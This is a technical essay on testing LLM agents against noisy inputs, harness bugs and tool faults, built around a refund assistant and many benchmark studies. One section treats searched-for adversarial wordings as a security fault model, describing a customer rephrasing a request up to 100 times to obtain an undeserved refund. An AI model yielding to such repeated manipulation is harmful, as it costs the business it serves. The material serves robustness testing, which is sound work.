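The table shows common perturbations of the message "Please refund the headphones, they arrived broken."

| Perturbation | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Character swap | Please reufnd the headphones… | Exchange two adjacent letters |
| Neighbouring key | Please refubd the headphones… | Replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard |
| Synonym | Please reimburse the headphones… | Pick a word with a similar meaning |
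| Paraphrase | My headphones came broken and I'd like my money back. | Ask a language model to reword the message |
| Format change | please refund the headphones they arrived broken | Remove capitals and punctuation |
| Speech noise | um please refund the the head phones… | Add hesitations, or transcribe a recording |

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a typo generator called MulTypo. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so "headphones" is about 2.2 times as likely to get a typo as "in". It then picks a position in the word, favouring later letters, and replaces, inserts or deletes a character or swaps two. Replacements come from neighbouring keys, and swaps occur only between letters that a trained typist would type with different hands.

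Other tools rely more on a language model. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) prompts a model to add realistic typing errors, so their realism depends on what that model has learned about typing. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) changes more than the wording. It makes quantities vague or adds a late change of mind, and it specifies in advance which request the agent should follow.

### Measuring the loss

The usual measure is the relative drop in score,

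1 − (score with perturbation / score without it).

Measuring a loss in points or as a percentage of the original score can lead to different conclusions. If one model's score falls from 80 to 72 and another's from 40 to 32, both lose 8 points, but the first loses 10% of its score and the second loses 20%. In *RealWebAssist* (2025), an agent built on GPT-4o followed real users' spoken instructions on websites. It completed about 10.3% of tasks with exact transcripts, 8.4% with transcripts from speech-recognition software, and 6.5% when the researchers added background noise. The agent lost 18% of its successes in the first step and 23% of the remaining ones in the second. In points, each loss is 1.9, which looks small given that the noise raised the share of wrong words from 1.4% to 28.1%.

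A drop in score is a net figure, since a perturbation fixes some answers and breaks others. Rounding differences in the serving software also change some answers without any perturbation. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) ran the same clean questions twice in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, and 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong.

A perturbation can also change the request itself. Suppose a customer writes "Refund the headphones unless you can replace them by Friday", and a paraphrasing model shortens this to "Refund the headphones". If a replacement is in stock, the benchmark's correct answer is still a replacement, so a refund counts as a failure even though the assistant followed the shortened request.

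Hu and colleagues found that when dictation tools condense what a user said, accuracy falls by 24.1% in relative terms, but by only 14.9% on questions whose meaning survived, according to a judge model. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) had people check 210 cases in which a model answered correctly from the original text but wrongly from an edited version. In 14% of these cases, people couldn't find the right answer in the edited text either. Altered meanings are likely to be more common among the failures than in the whole test set, so a tester with little time should check the failures first.

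### PromptRobust and searched-for typos

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 4,788 altered prompts. The tests changed the instructions, such as "classify this review as positive or negative", but not the review. In the refund assistant, the shop's developers write the instructions, so a typo there would affect every conversation until someone fixed it. *PromptBench* (2023), a related software library, reports similar tests.

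On average, replacing words with similar ones lowered scores by 31–33%, and altering characters lowered them by 17–21%. The drop varied widely between models, from 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, to 8% for GPT-4.

But for most of the attacks, an algorithm searched for changes that made the model fail, which took about 100 passes through the test data for a typical prompt. Searching on GPT-4 would have cost too much, so GPT-4 was tested with the prompts that had worked against ChatGPT, and its 8% drop may partly reflect this easier test. When Zhu and colleagues moved character-level changes between ChatGPT and two other models, Flan-T5-large and UL2, the average drop was at most 4%. Synonyms transferred better, with a drop of up to 18%. Most of the damage from the typos therefore depended on choosing them for a particular model, which customers don't do.

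*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites these drops of 20–33% to support its prediction that legal AI will perform much worse for people without a lawyer. The typos behind these figures were selected to fool models from 2023, so they are poor evidence for this. The prediction may still be right, since people without a lawyer also leave out facts a lawyer would include.

### Random errors and newer models

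Zhao and colleagues inserted random typos and tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. With typos in 10% of words, instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their score, depending on model family and size. The models were fairly robust when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but lost more in mathematics. The effect also varied by language. Google's Gemma models scored 2.0% higher with typos in English, which is probably noise, but 11.9% lower in Russian. English results are therefore an unreliable guide for a shop with Russian-speaking customers.

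Hu and colleagues compared typing with speaking in about 550,000 answers from five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Typing errors reduced accuracy by 3.0% on average and the main speech perturbations by 9.7%, both in relative terms. The difference appeared only when a model had to work out an answer or write code, not on multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of words contained a typo, then fell quickly. When every word had one, scores on school mathematics problems were 30 to 40 points lower. Many benchmarks alter well over 12% of words. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) alters up to 30%, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) up to 75%.

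The number of altered characters was a poor predictor of the damage. With 15.7% of characters changed, replacing letters reduced performance by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling them reduced it by only 2.4. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to how many of the original tokens survive. For example, "refund" may be a single token, whereas "refubd" breaks into fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data. *AgentPerturb* (2026) similarly found that, for one agent, rewording a tool description, the smallest kind of edit, did more damage than removing a tool.

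Reasoning before answering helped with typos but not with every kind of noise. In one model, Qwen3-8B, it removed the 7.3-point loss from randomly replaced letters, but the loss from condensed speech grew from 27.0 to 33.5 points. This comparison used only 164 problems. Hu and colleagues caution that their figures don't estimate losses for the much stronger models behind commercial voice assistants.

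For an assistant that uses tools, spelling may matter less than what the customer asks for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, went through logs of real conversations with agents and found five kinds of user noise: vague requests, contradictions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. They added this noise to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The average success rate across the tested models fell from 0.64 to 0.56, a relative drop of about 11%. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.72 and OpenAI's o3 from 0.70 to 0.68. Contradictions did the most harm, while vague requests did little. (Noise in the tools' replies did more damage than noise from users.)

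Wang and colleagues took the kinds of noise from real use, but a language model wrote the individual messages. The researchers had tuned its prompt to make a strong reference agent fail as often as possible while keeping the task solvable. The 11% loss is therefore probably larger than ordinary customers' messages would cause, but measuring the difference would require a comparison with unmodified messages.

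### Natural and synthetic errors

Real typos differ from simulated ones. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) examined about 40 natural errors in German, of which 34% came from spelling words by sound and 32% from missing letters. Hu and colleagues simulated six typing errors, none of which removes a letter.

The share of each error type also depends on where the data come from. In *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021), substitutions made up 38.8% of typos, insertions 32.7% and swaps 10.8%. Its data support the common assumption that people hit neighbouring keys by mistake, but *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) reports that corrections on the programming site GitHub contradict it. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) reports that people hit the wrong key for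 about 8–9% of letters on a touchscreen. Autocorrect repairs many of these errors before anyone sends the message, but it also creates new ones, such as turning "you're far" into "you're fat", which a generator that produces only misspelled words misses.

Simulated errors can do more damage than natural ones largely because there are more of them. In *NoiseQA* (2021), synthetic typos lowered the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of older question-answering models by 11.1 points, while natural typos lowered it by 2.4. The synthetic typos affected about 25% of the words in a question, and the natural ones only about 9%. If damage were proportional to the number of typos, synthetic typos in 9% of words would lower the score by 4.0 points, so the difference in frequency explains most of the gap. The rest may come from which words people misspell, since typos in nouns and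 adjectives did almost twice as much harm as typos in words such as "the".

Zhao and colleagues compared simulated typos with real edits from Wikipedia's revision history, inserting both at the same rates to make the comparison fairer. The table shows one Gemma model's scores on mathematics problems.

| Words altered | Random character edits | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
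| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

MulTypo matches the real edits well at 10%, where random edits are too harsh, but it is far too gentle at 70%. Part of the gap at 70% may come from the Wikipedia data, which include some replacements by words with a different meaning. Few customers misspell 70% of their words, so the agreement at 10% matters more, although it does not hold for every task. On a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions at 10%, the model scored 43.4 with MulTypo and 37.8 with the Wikipedia edits.

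Natural errors can also give misleading results if researchers select them for the failures they cause. Wu and colleagues replaced Wikipedia passages in reading tests with later versions of the same passages. The edits include corrections, new facts and occasional vandalism, so they are closer to changes in a shop's help pages than to customers' typos. On the full SQuAD 1.1 test set, the score of DeBERTa-large, an older model, fell by 0.52%. On a smaller set of examples chosen because similar models had failed on them, it fell by 15.16%, nearly thirty times as much. GPT-4o, which was not used to select the examples, dropped by 7.79% on the same set.

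Real messages also differ from benchmark questions in more than spelling. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found that, on a test of everyday reasoning, typos alone lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while wording typical of second-language speakers lowered it by 10 to 12.

### Worst-case inputs as a security fault model

Some people search for wordings that make a model fail. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can rephrase the request until the assistant agrees. If 2% of possible wordings succeed, an honest customer who misunderstands the return policy and asks once has a 2% chance of getting a wrong refund. A dishonest customer who tries 100 independently chosen wordings has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once.

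Security researchers have good reason to look for the worst input instead of averaging over typical ones, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists input perturbations among the attacks on language models. The fault model then consists of what the attacker may do, such as send any text in up to 100 attempts. How often an input occurs in normal use no longer matters, because an attacker who finds a successful wording can use it every time. The defences also differ, since limiting the number of attempts would help against this attacker but not help honest customers who misspell words.

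Zhu and colleagues, however, say they used attacks to simulate ordinary users' mistakes. They support this with a survey in which at least 85% of participants found the altered prompts acceptable. This is evidence that a person could have written such a prompt, but not that people often do. Typos found by search can pass the representativeness check on type and still fail the one on frequency. The 17–21% drop therefore does not estimate how much ordinary typos reduce reliability, just as the 87% above does not estimate anything about honest customers.

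*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) acknowledges that random synthetic typos differ from natural errors, but values them as a stress test whose intensity researchers can adjust. Raising the typo rate until a model fails is useful for comparing models, as long as researchers don't present the failure point as typical of normal use.

### The six checks for noisy inputs

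| Check | Typing errors | Dictated messages | Contradictory requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Include missing letters, phonetic spellings and autocorrect mistakes | Include rewriting by dictation software | Take examples from real conversations |
| Frequency | Count errors per message in the shop's chats | Compare recordings with transcripts | Count customers who change their minds |
| Location | See how often errors hit order numbers | See how often the software mishears amounts | Note when in the conversation they occur |
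| Persistence | The typo stays in the transcript | The same software may repeat its mistake | Lasts until the assistant asks |
| Effect | Compare refunds, not wording | Compare refunds, not wording | Let employees decide the right outcome first |
| Fidelity | Count the words that changed | Count the words that changed | Check that the task is still solvable |

Agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments were most sensitive to noise in the middle of a task, so the timing of noise matters. Retrying does not fix a typo because the harness would send the same text again, but asking the customer to clarify may produce a clean message.

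How often these inputs occur is easier to check than the frequency of hardware or serving faults, because chat logs record what people typed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the public dataset WildChat, a collection of one million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. But ChatGPT users may write differently from customers asking for help with broken headphones.

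Instead of using a typo generator, the shop could take 1,000 real messages, have employees correct the language without changing the meaning, and run both versions through the assistant. The errors would then be real, so their type, frequency and location would be realistic. But their effect may be small. If 7.5% of outcomes flip by chance, as in Hu and colleagues' repeated runs, about 75 of the 1,000 pairs will differ even if the errors have no effect, and the difference in success rate will have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points (√75 / 1,000). The shop would need to run each message several times to detect a loss of one point.

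## Bugs in the code around the model

The refund assistant's harness is ordinary software, and many of its bugs would look familiar to any programmer. In Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, the model used backticks in its description of a code change. The harness passed the description to the shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, so that part of the description vanished. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness killed a command that had run too long but left running a process that the command had started. The harness then waited indefinitely for that process to close its output.

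Both bugs are among 255 that *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) collected from the issue trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. The paper calls these bugs "agent-reactive" because each one appears only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. The response itself may be fine, as the backticks were. Of 3,037 actively discussed bug reports that involved a call to a model, only 8.4% fitted this definition, and the others did not depend on what the model wrote.

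### Three bug reports from cause to symptom

In the most discussed of the 255 reports, a LangChain user connected a conversational agent to the open model flan-t5-xl. LangChain's parser looked for labels such as "Thought" and "Action" in each reply to find the next tool call. The model replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?", a reasonable reply to a customer but one without labels. The parser raised an exception and the agent stopped. One could say the fault is that the parser accepts only one format, a fault that stays dormant as long as the model uses that format. One could also attribute the failure to the model not following the format, or to the user's choice of model.

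In Gemini-CLI, the model sometimes returned an empty reply, often after the agent had loaded many files. The harness then silently dropped the user's latest message and carried on. In the refund assistant, a customer might write "actually, please send a replacement instead". If the same bug occurs, the next prompt contains only the original request, and the customer gets a refund they no longer want. A later workaround in Gemini-CLI retries the request and shows an error if every attempt fails.

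The Codex report concerns lost state. An agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted the long conversation, replacing it with a short summary that omitted the edits. The agent then produced a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. The edits were still on disk, so only the agent's record of them was wrong. If a refund assistant lost its record of a payment this way, it might pay the customer twice.

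Of the three bugs, only the LangChain one produces an error signal. Silent errors were the most common symptom among the 255 bugs, with 108 cases, ahead of crashes (71), error messages in place of output (34), retry loops (33) and hangs (9). They were especially common when the model did not follow an instruction (54 of 67 cases), because its reply was usually still well-formed and the harness had no reason to reject it.

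People often disagree about where to fix these bugs. In one case, a Codex agent overwrote a user's changes to a file. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit, but an OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem had to be solved in the model. Users proposed changes to the harness or complained about it in 66% of the 255 reports. Developers merged a change to the harness in 24% and explicitly blamed the model in 15%. In most of the remaining reports, developers joined the discussion but didn't settle on where to fix the problem.

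### Five collections of bug reports

Four other studies sort bug reports whether or not the model's response triggered the bug. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) draws its sample from the repositories of agent frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) looks for bugs in the agents that developers build with frameworks, and the GitHub part of the study excludes the frameworks' own repositories. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) gives a taxonomy for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through that protocol. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies people who run or fine-tune (train further) DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own machines.

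| Study | Sample | Labelling | Agreement on fault labels (kappa) | Largest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 385 issues and code changes from 40 repositories | Two authors, in batches of 25 | Not given | Infrastructure faults (155); mismatched data formats as the cause (28%) |
| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face | Two PhD students, except for Hugging Face | 0.93 for bug type on Stack Overflow | Logic bugs (23% on Stack Overflow, 30% on GitHub) |
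| Chen and colleagues | 255 issues from four projects | Two authors, who both labelled only 5% of the 3,037 candidates | Not given | Silent errors (42%); ignored instructions as the trigger (26%) |
| Taraghi and colleagues | 407 issues from MCP server repositories | Two authors, in 16 batches | Not given | Faults between server and tools (32%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 705 issues about three model families | Two people per issue, from a team of six | Above 0.92 | Crashes (61%); environment faults as the cause (45%) |

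Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of reports they label alike and *c* is the share they would label alike by chance. If they agree on 90% of reports and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

The agreement figure from Yu and colleagues is the most convincing, because two people independently labelled every issue after a trial on 50. In the Stack Overflow study by Islam and colleagues, the annotators compared labels at eleven points and discussed their disagreements each time. They agreed only slightly at first, so the final figure of 0.93 shows that two people can learn to agree, but not that a third person would choose the same labels. The other studies report kappa only for earlier steps, if at all. Shah and colleagues reached only 0.32 when they first tried to decide which repositories contained agent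 software, and 0.83 after refining the criteria. They describe 385 faults, but their published counts add up to 370 fault types, 352 symptoms and 361 causes, and they base their percentages on these smaller totals.

A bug report may not contain enough information to identify the cause. Islam and colleagues built an agent that labels reports and tested it on posts from the Hugging Face forums. It matched 39.4% of a human annotator's labels when given only the title and original post, and 59.3% when also given the replies that solved the problem.

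The largest classes differ mainly because the people reporting the bugs were doing different things. The users in Yu and colleagues' study were trying to run large models on their own computers, so 320 of 705 failures came from the environment, such as incompatible library versions. The developers in Islam and colleagues' study were writing new programs, so they more often used the wrong function or left out a necessary step. Neither distribution would match the failures of a refund assistant that has been answering customers for a year.

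Three of the bug types that Islam and colleagues list are specific to language models: code that can't parse the model's output, badly constructed prompts, and requests for something the model can't do. Together they account for only 15.8% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 8.4% on GitHub. The researchers also classify outdated imports and insufficient computing resources as unique to agents, but programmers had both problems long before agents existed.

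Shares are also easy to misread when studies use different denominators. Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that depend on the model's response, and 19% of those were template conflicts, in which the reply did not fit the parser's template. The share for parsing bugs on Stack Overflow is 3.6%. Template conflicts are 1.6% of all 3,037 reports Chen and colleagues examined, so there is no sign that their four projects had unusually bad parsers.

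### One study's cause, another study's symptom

The table compares how four of the studies classify the same events. The MCP taxonomy is missing because it sorts faults by where in the system developers introduced or fixed them.

| Event | Shah and colleagues | Islam and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library versions clash | Cause: dependency drift | Cause: requirement violation | Left out | Cause: dependency incompatibility |
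| A reply has the wrong format | Cause: data schema mismatch | Bug type: parsing bug | Trigger: message template conflict | – |
| No output comes back | – | Effect: empty response | Trigger: empty response | – |
| Something fails without an error message | Cause: error propagation failure | Effect: silent fail | Symptom: silent error | Symptom: incorrect functionality |
| Memory runs out | Cause: resource limit violation | Bug type: resource limitation | – | Symptom and cause |

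The studies agree most on library versions, which every study that includes them treats as a cause. They differ most on empty responses. Chen and colleagues start from an empty reply by the model and ask what the harness did with it, whereas Islam and colleagues start from a system that produced nothing and ask why. A tester could inject an empty model reply, but a system's failure to produce output is a result to measure. Similar names can also refer to different events. An "argument bug" in Islam and colleagues is a programmer's mistake in calling a library, while "unexpected tool arguments" in Chen and colleagues come from the model.

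Crashes with the same symptom can have different causes. Yu and colleagues list 54 crashes in which a graphics processor ran out of memory, but only 22 failures caused by the processor having too little memory. At least 32 of the crashes therefore had another cause, such as a wrong setting. A tester who reproduced all 54 by using a processor with less memory would inject the wrong type of fault in most cases.

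In their data, 41 of the 51 bugs (80%) in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and related text processing led to wrong or meaningless output. But 239 failures had that symptom, so these bugs caused only 17% of them. Incompatible libraries and similar problems caused 28%. Injecting a tokenizer bug will therefore probably produce bad output, but bad output alone does not show that the tokenizer is responsible.

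Shah and colleagues searched for such links systematically and found, for example, that 93% of installation errors came from changes in dependencies. But some of their links add little to the definitions, such as the finding that two thirds of failures to handle exceptions appear as "unhandled exceptions".

### What public bug reports leave out

Researchers need bug reports that they can understand, so their collections leave out some of the bugs testers would most like to know about. Taraghi and colleagues used a language model to filter 3,591 bug reports, removing 309 that developers had closed as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Shah and colleagues also removed irreproducible reports, and Chen and colleagues required a linked code change or a minimum number of commenters, depending on the project. Like Microsoft's incident records, the collections therefore underrepresent silent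 errors and bugs that engineers struggle to reproduce.

The collections also contain many bugs that would never reach a customer. In Shah and colleagues, 60 of 352 symptoms are failed builds or installations, which engineers would see before deployment, so these reports fail the location check for a running system. Some bugs, however, could appear long after launch in a system that installs library updates automatically. For example, an update to OpenAI's client library ended support for a timeout setting used by AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, and AutoGen's requests to the model began to fail.

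Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the relevance of the paper's fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average. The ratings support the claim that such faults occur, but they don't show how often. One participant noted that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, which a taxonomy built from bug reports and code fixes can easily miss.

The MCP survey shows that counts of bug reports can be misleading. Two thirds of respondents had encountered faults in how servers handle a tool's reply, more than had encountered any other kind. Yet these faults received only 18 (4%) of the 419 labels that Taraghi and colleagues assigned to bug reports, while missing or incompatible software that kept the server from working received 49. The survey counts a developer who has met a fault once the same as one who meets it daily, so its figures and the label counts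 measure different things. Still, a tester who weighted faults by the number of reports would give little attention to a problem that most respondents have had.

### Injecting harness bugs

For an ordinary harness bug, a tester can take a fix and undo it. In one CrewAI report, the model called a tool for asking another agent a question but left out which agent to ask. The harness filled the gap with Python's empty value and passed it on, and the user saw an obscure error message. A check before the call would have caught this, and the developers of Gemini-CLI fixed a similar crash by rejecting calls without a file path. The refund assistant might contain such a check:

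```
amount = call.get("amount")
if amount is None:
    return "Please give an amount"
send_refund(order, amount)
```

Deleting the "if" and the line below it reproduces the most common type of mistake in Duraes and Madeira's field study, and G-SWFIT has an operator for it. If the model then omits the amount, the payment service might refund the whole order, including items the customer is keeping.

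The injected bug stays dormant until the model omits the amount from a refund call. If the model does this in 1 of every 200 refund calls, a test of 100 conversations with one refund call each has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never activating the bug. Chen and colleagues recommend recording or imitating the model's response instead of waiting for the model to produce it again. The tester can replace one reply with a saved tool call that has no amount, which activates the bug every time. The experiment then no longer measures how often the model omits the amount, so that rate has to come from the shop's logs.

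Some reported bugs have no fix to undo. Developers merged a harness change for only 62 of the 255 agent-reactive bugs, mostly to handle unexpected tool arguments and replies in the wrong format. They merged one for 11 of the 67 bugs where the model ignored an instruction.

A tester can compare harnesses by giving each one the same troublesome reply, but must leave their code unchanged. The reports in Chen and colleagues suggest the results would differ considerably between harnesses. The table shows what happened in the 62 cases where the model supplied unexpected tool arguments.

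| Harness | Silent error | Crash | Error shown | Retry loop | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini-CLI | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| LangChain | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

LangChain often propagates the underlying Python exception, which stops the agent. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model, which can correct the call or repeat the mistake until something stops it. The counts don't show which harness is best, because nobody knows how many unexpected arguments each one handled without trouble. An injection experiment could measure that.

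A tester can turn the three reports described earlier into tests in a similar way. For the parser, the tester replays a reply without the expected labels. For the dropped message, a proxy returns an empty reply marked as successful, and the tester checks whether the customer's last message is still in the next prompt. For the lost state, the tester deletes a completed payment from the summary and checks whether the assistant pays again. This last test reflects a real risk only if the shop's conversations get long enough for the harness to compact them. The tester should also keep the payment missing for the rest of the conversation, as the edits were in Codex.

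For mistakes in the harness's own Python code, testers can draw on a much larger collection, *PyResBugs* (2025). It contains 5,007 Python bugs that escaped testing and reached production, so it avoids the installation failures that fill the issue trackers. An injector can apply fixed rules, as G-SWFIT does, or use a model trained on past bugs to write the faulty code. A September 2026 study compares both approaches in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. Neither *PyResBugs* nor the OpenStack study covers agent code, so a tester who borrows from them assumes that programmers make the same mistakes in a harness as elsewhere. That assumption seems reasonable for a forgotten check, but much less so for a parser that fails on one model's style of reply.

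Earlier collections of machine-learning bugs may be unreliable. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compared faults from five collections that researchers use to evaluate testing and repair tools with the original reports. Only 18.5% of the faults it analysed met its conditions for realism, and attempts to reproduce faults succeeded 52% of the time.

Agent bugs are likely to be harder to preserve. Reproducing the LangChain crash takes the old parser and one sentence of model output, but reproducing the Codex bug takes a particular version of the harness, a long conversation, a set of half-edited files and a summary that the model may never write again. Anyone collecting such bugs should store the model's replies with the code.

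## Tool faults drawn from public bug reports

A harness without bugs can still pay the wrong refund if a tool fails. Testers can inject such failures at the tool interface, but they need to decide how often each kind should occur. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo (2025) tested a LangChain agent on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and injected each of five faults in 45 of the 225 runs. The faults were a tool that rejects every call, one that responds slowly, one that never responds, and two kinds of wrong answer.

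All 45 runs with slow tools ended in a correct answer because the agent waited. With tools that never responded, 28 of 45 runs hit the 60-second time limit. The average over all five faults therefore depends on the share given to each fault, and equal shares were chosen only for convenience.

Iannillo and colleagues later built MCP-Injector, which takes its mix of faults from public bug reports. It is a proxy that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and can alter, delay or withhold the servers' replies. It works without changes to the agent or the tools.

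### From repositories to labelled reports

In September 2025, the researchers collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers from two online catalogues. They downloaded up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each, and combined related comments and commits into 103,166 threads. Filtering removed 45,926 threads and left 57,240. Only 7,055 of the removed threads were duplicates, build problems or threads in other languages, and the paper does not itemise the rest.

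GPT-4o then assigned each thread a failure mode and a persistence class, for about $800 in total. It classified 42,411 threads (74%) as not describing a failure.

To check the labels, two researchers independently labelled 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Kappa was 0.93 for the failure mode and 0.80 for persistence. It is unclear from the paper whether these values measure agreement between the two researchers or between people and GPT-4o, and only the second would measure GPT-4o's accuracy.

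The researchers also took only five threads from each combination of labels. Applying that rule to the published counts, and taking every thread where a combination has fewer than five, gives exactly 117. They therefore checked only five of the 9,075 threads in the largest class and five of the 42,411 non-failures. If 5% of those non-failures were actually failures, the profile would be missing about 2,100 failures, more than it contains in any class except the largest. A random sample of five non-failures would include none of them 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

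For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, started from the same 1,774 repositories and selected threads by bug labels and keywords. In a random sample of 100 threads, 80 were ordinary programming problems unrelated to MCP. After stricter filtering, they read 2,016 threads and confirmed 833 as runtime faults in MCP servers. These results give some reason for concern because many bug reports in these repositories clearly have nothing to do with tool calls, though GPT-4o may well be better than a keyword filter at identifying them.

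### Eighteen weights

MCP-Injector has six failure modes and three persistence classes, which make 18 combinations. The weight of each combination is its share of the 13,824 threads that have both a failure mode and a definite persistence class. For permanent explicit errors, the weight is 9,075 / 13,824 = 65.6%. The table shows the thread count and weight for every combination.

| Failure mode | What the injector does | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient |
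|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 9,075 (65.6%) | 669 (4.8%) | 97 (0.7%) |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words | 1,733 (12.5%) | 155 (1.1%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Silent drop | Never answers | 963 (7.0%) | 167 (1.2%) | 4 (0.03%) |
| Invalid output | Changes the data type, such as text to a number | 511 (3.7%) | 47 (0.3%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Minor mistake | Alters a character in about 8% of the words | 177 (1.3%) | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
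| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 157 (1.1%) | 51 (0.4%) | 1 (0.01%) |

Permanent faults account for 91.3% of the total weight, intermittent faults for 8.0% and transient faults for 0.75%. Three of the weights are each based on a single thread.

Slow and hanging tools took up 40% of the runs in *ChaosLLM* but have 9.7% of the weight here. A difference that large could change which of two agents scores higher.

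The bug reports determine how often the injector selects a delay, but not how long the delay lasts. Reports also seldom record how far a wrong answer was from the correct one. Iannillo and colleagues chose a delay of 30 seconds because it is half the connection's time limit, and they set the share of altered words by hand too.

### The experiment

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the planning agent that comes with MCP-Bench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. They ran each model-framework pair on 25 tasks, three times under each of three conditions: no proxy, a proxy that passed everything through unchanged, and a proxy that injected faults. There were 1,350 runs in total.

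The unchanged proxy had no statistically significant effect on scores, so it served as the baseline. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 0 to 10, and a run that did not finish got 0. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them, a loss of 4.85 points (95% confidence interval 4.48 to 5.22), or 60%. Unfinished runs account for little of this loss, since the score still fell by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

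No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition. The agent made no tool call in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the injector selected an intermittent fault that never fired. Excluding these 55 runs raises the loss from 60% to 67%.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because each task used a single server and every injected fault applied to all of that server's tools. An agent that met a permanent explicit error got an error from every call until the run ended, and the best it could do was admit this. In one run, an agent told the user that it could not query the map tool, offered to try another approach, and scored 0. In another, an agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

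If the payment service is down, the refund assistant should tell the customer and pass the case to an employee. A confident answer from memory would be dangerous. A tester therefore has to define the correct outcome for each fault before scoring the runs. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a benchmark called Bench2Robust does something similar by including failures that call for a retry, that call for an equivalent tool, or that leave no way to finish the task.

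### Model size, frameworks and unequal exposure

The experiment detected no advantage for the larger model. The two models differed by an estimated −0.009 in the share of their fault-free scores that they kept, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Over all runs, the agents kept about 0.40 of their score (3.23 / 8.08), so the interval includes an advantage nearly as large as that share. The interval is too wide to support the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

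With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. The interval for this 4.4-point difference runs from −0.2 to 9.3, and about half of the difference was present without faults. Among finished runs, the larger model's answers scored higher, 3.68 against 3.26. If unfinished runs count as 0, the scores are 3.35 for the larger model and 3.12 for the smaller one. The smaller model therefore looks more robust by completion rate and the larger one by score, but neither difference is convincing.

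The evidence for a difference between frameworks is only suggestive. LangChain agents lost 4.26 points. Compared with them, the MCP-Bench agent lost 0.93 points more (interval 0.01 to 1.86) and the OpenAI agent lost 0.84 more (interval −0.08 to 1.77). The researchers did not correct these two comparisons for multiple testing.

The agents also met different numbers of faults, because some called tools far more often than others.

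| Framework | Tool calls per run | Faults per run | Most common response to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 8.3 | 8.6 | Calls a different tool (68%) |
| LangChain | 2.5 | 2.3 | Stops and answers (44%) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1.9 | 1.8 | Stops and answers (49%) |

The averages for calls and faults come from separate analyses, which may explain why the first row has more faults than calls. The larger model also encountered more faults per run than the smaller one (4.6 versus 3.9).

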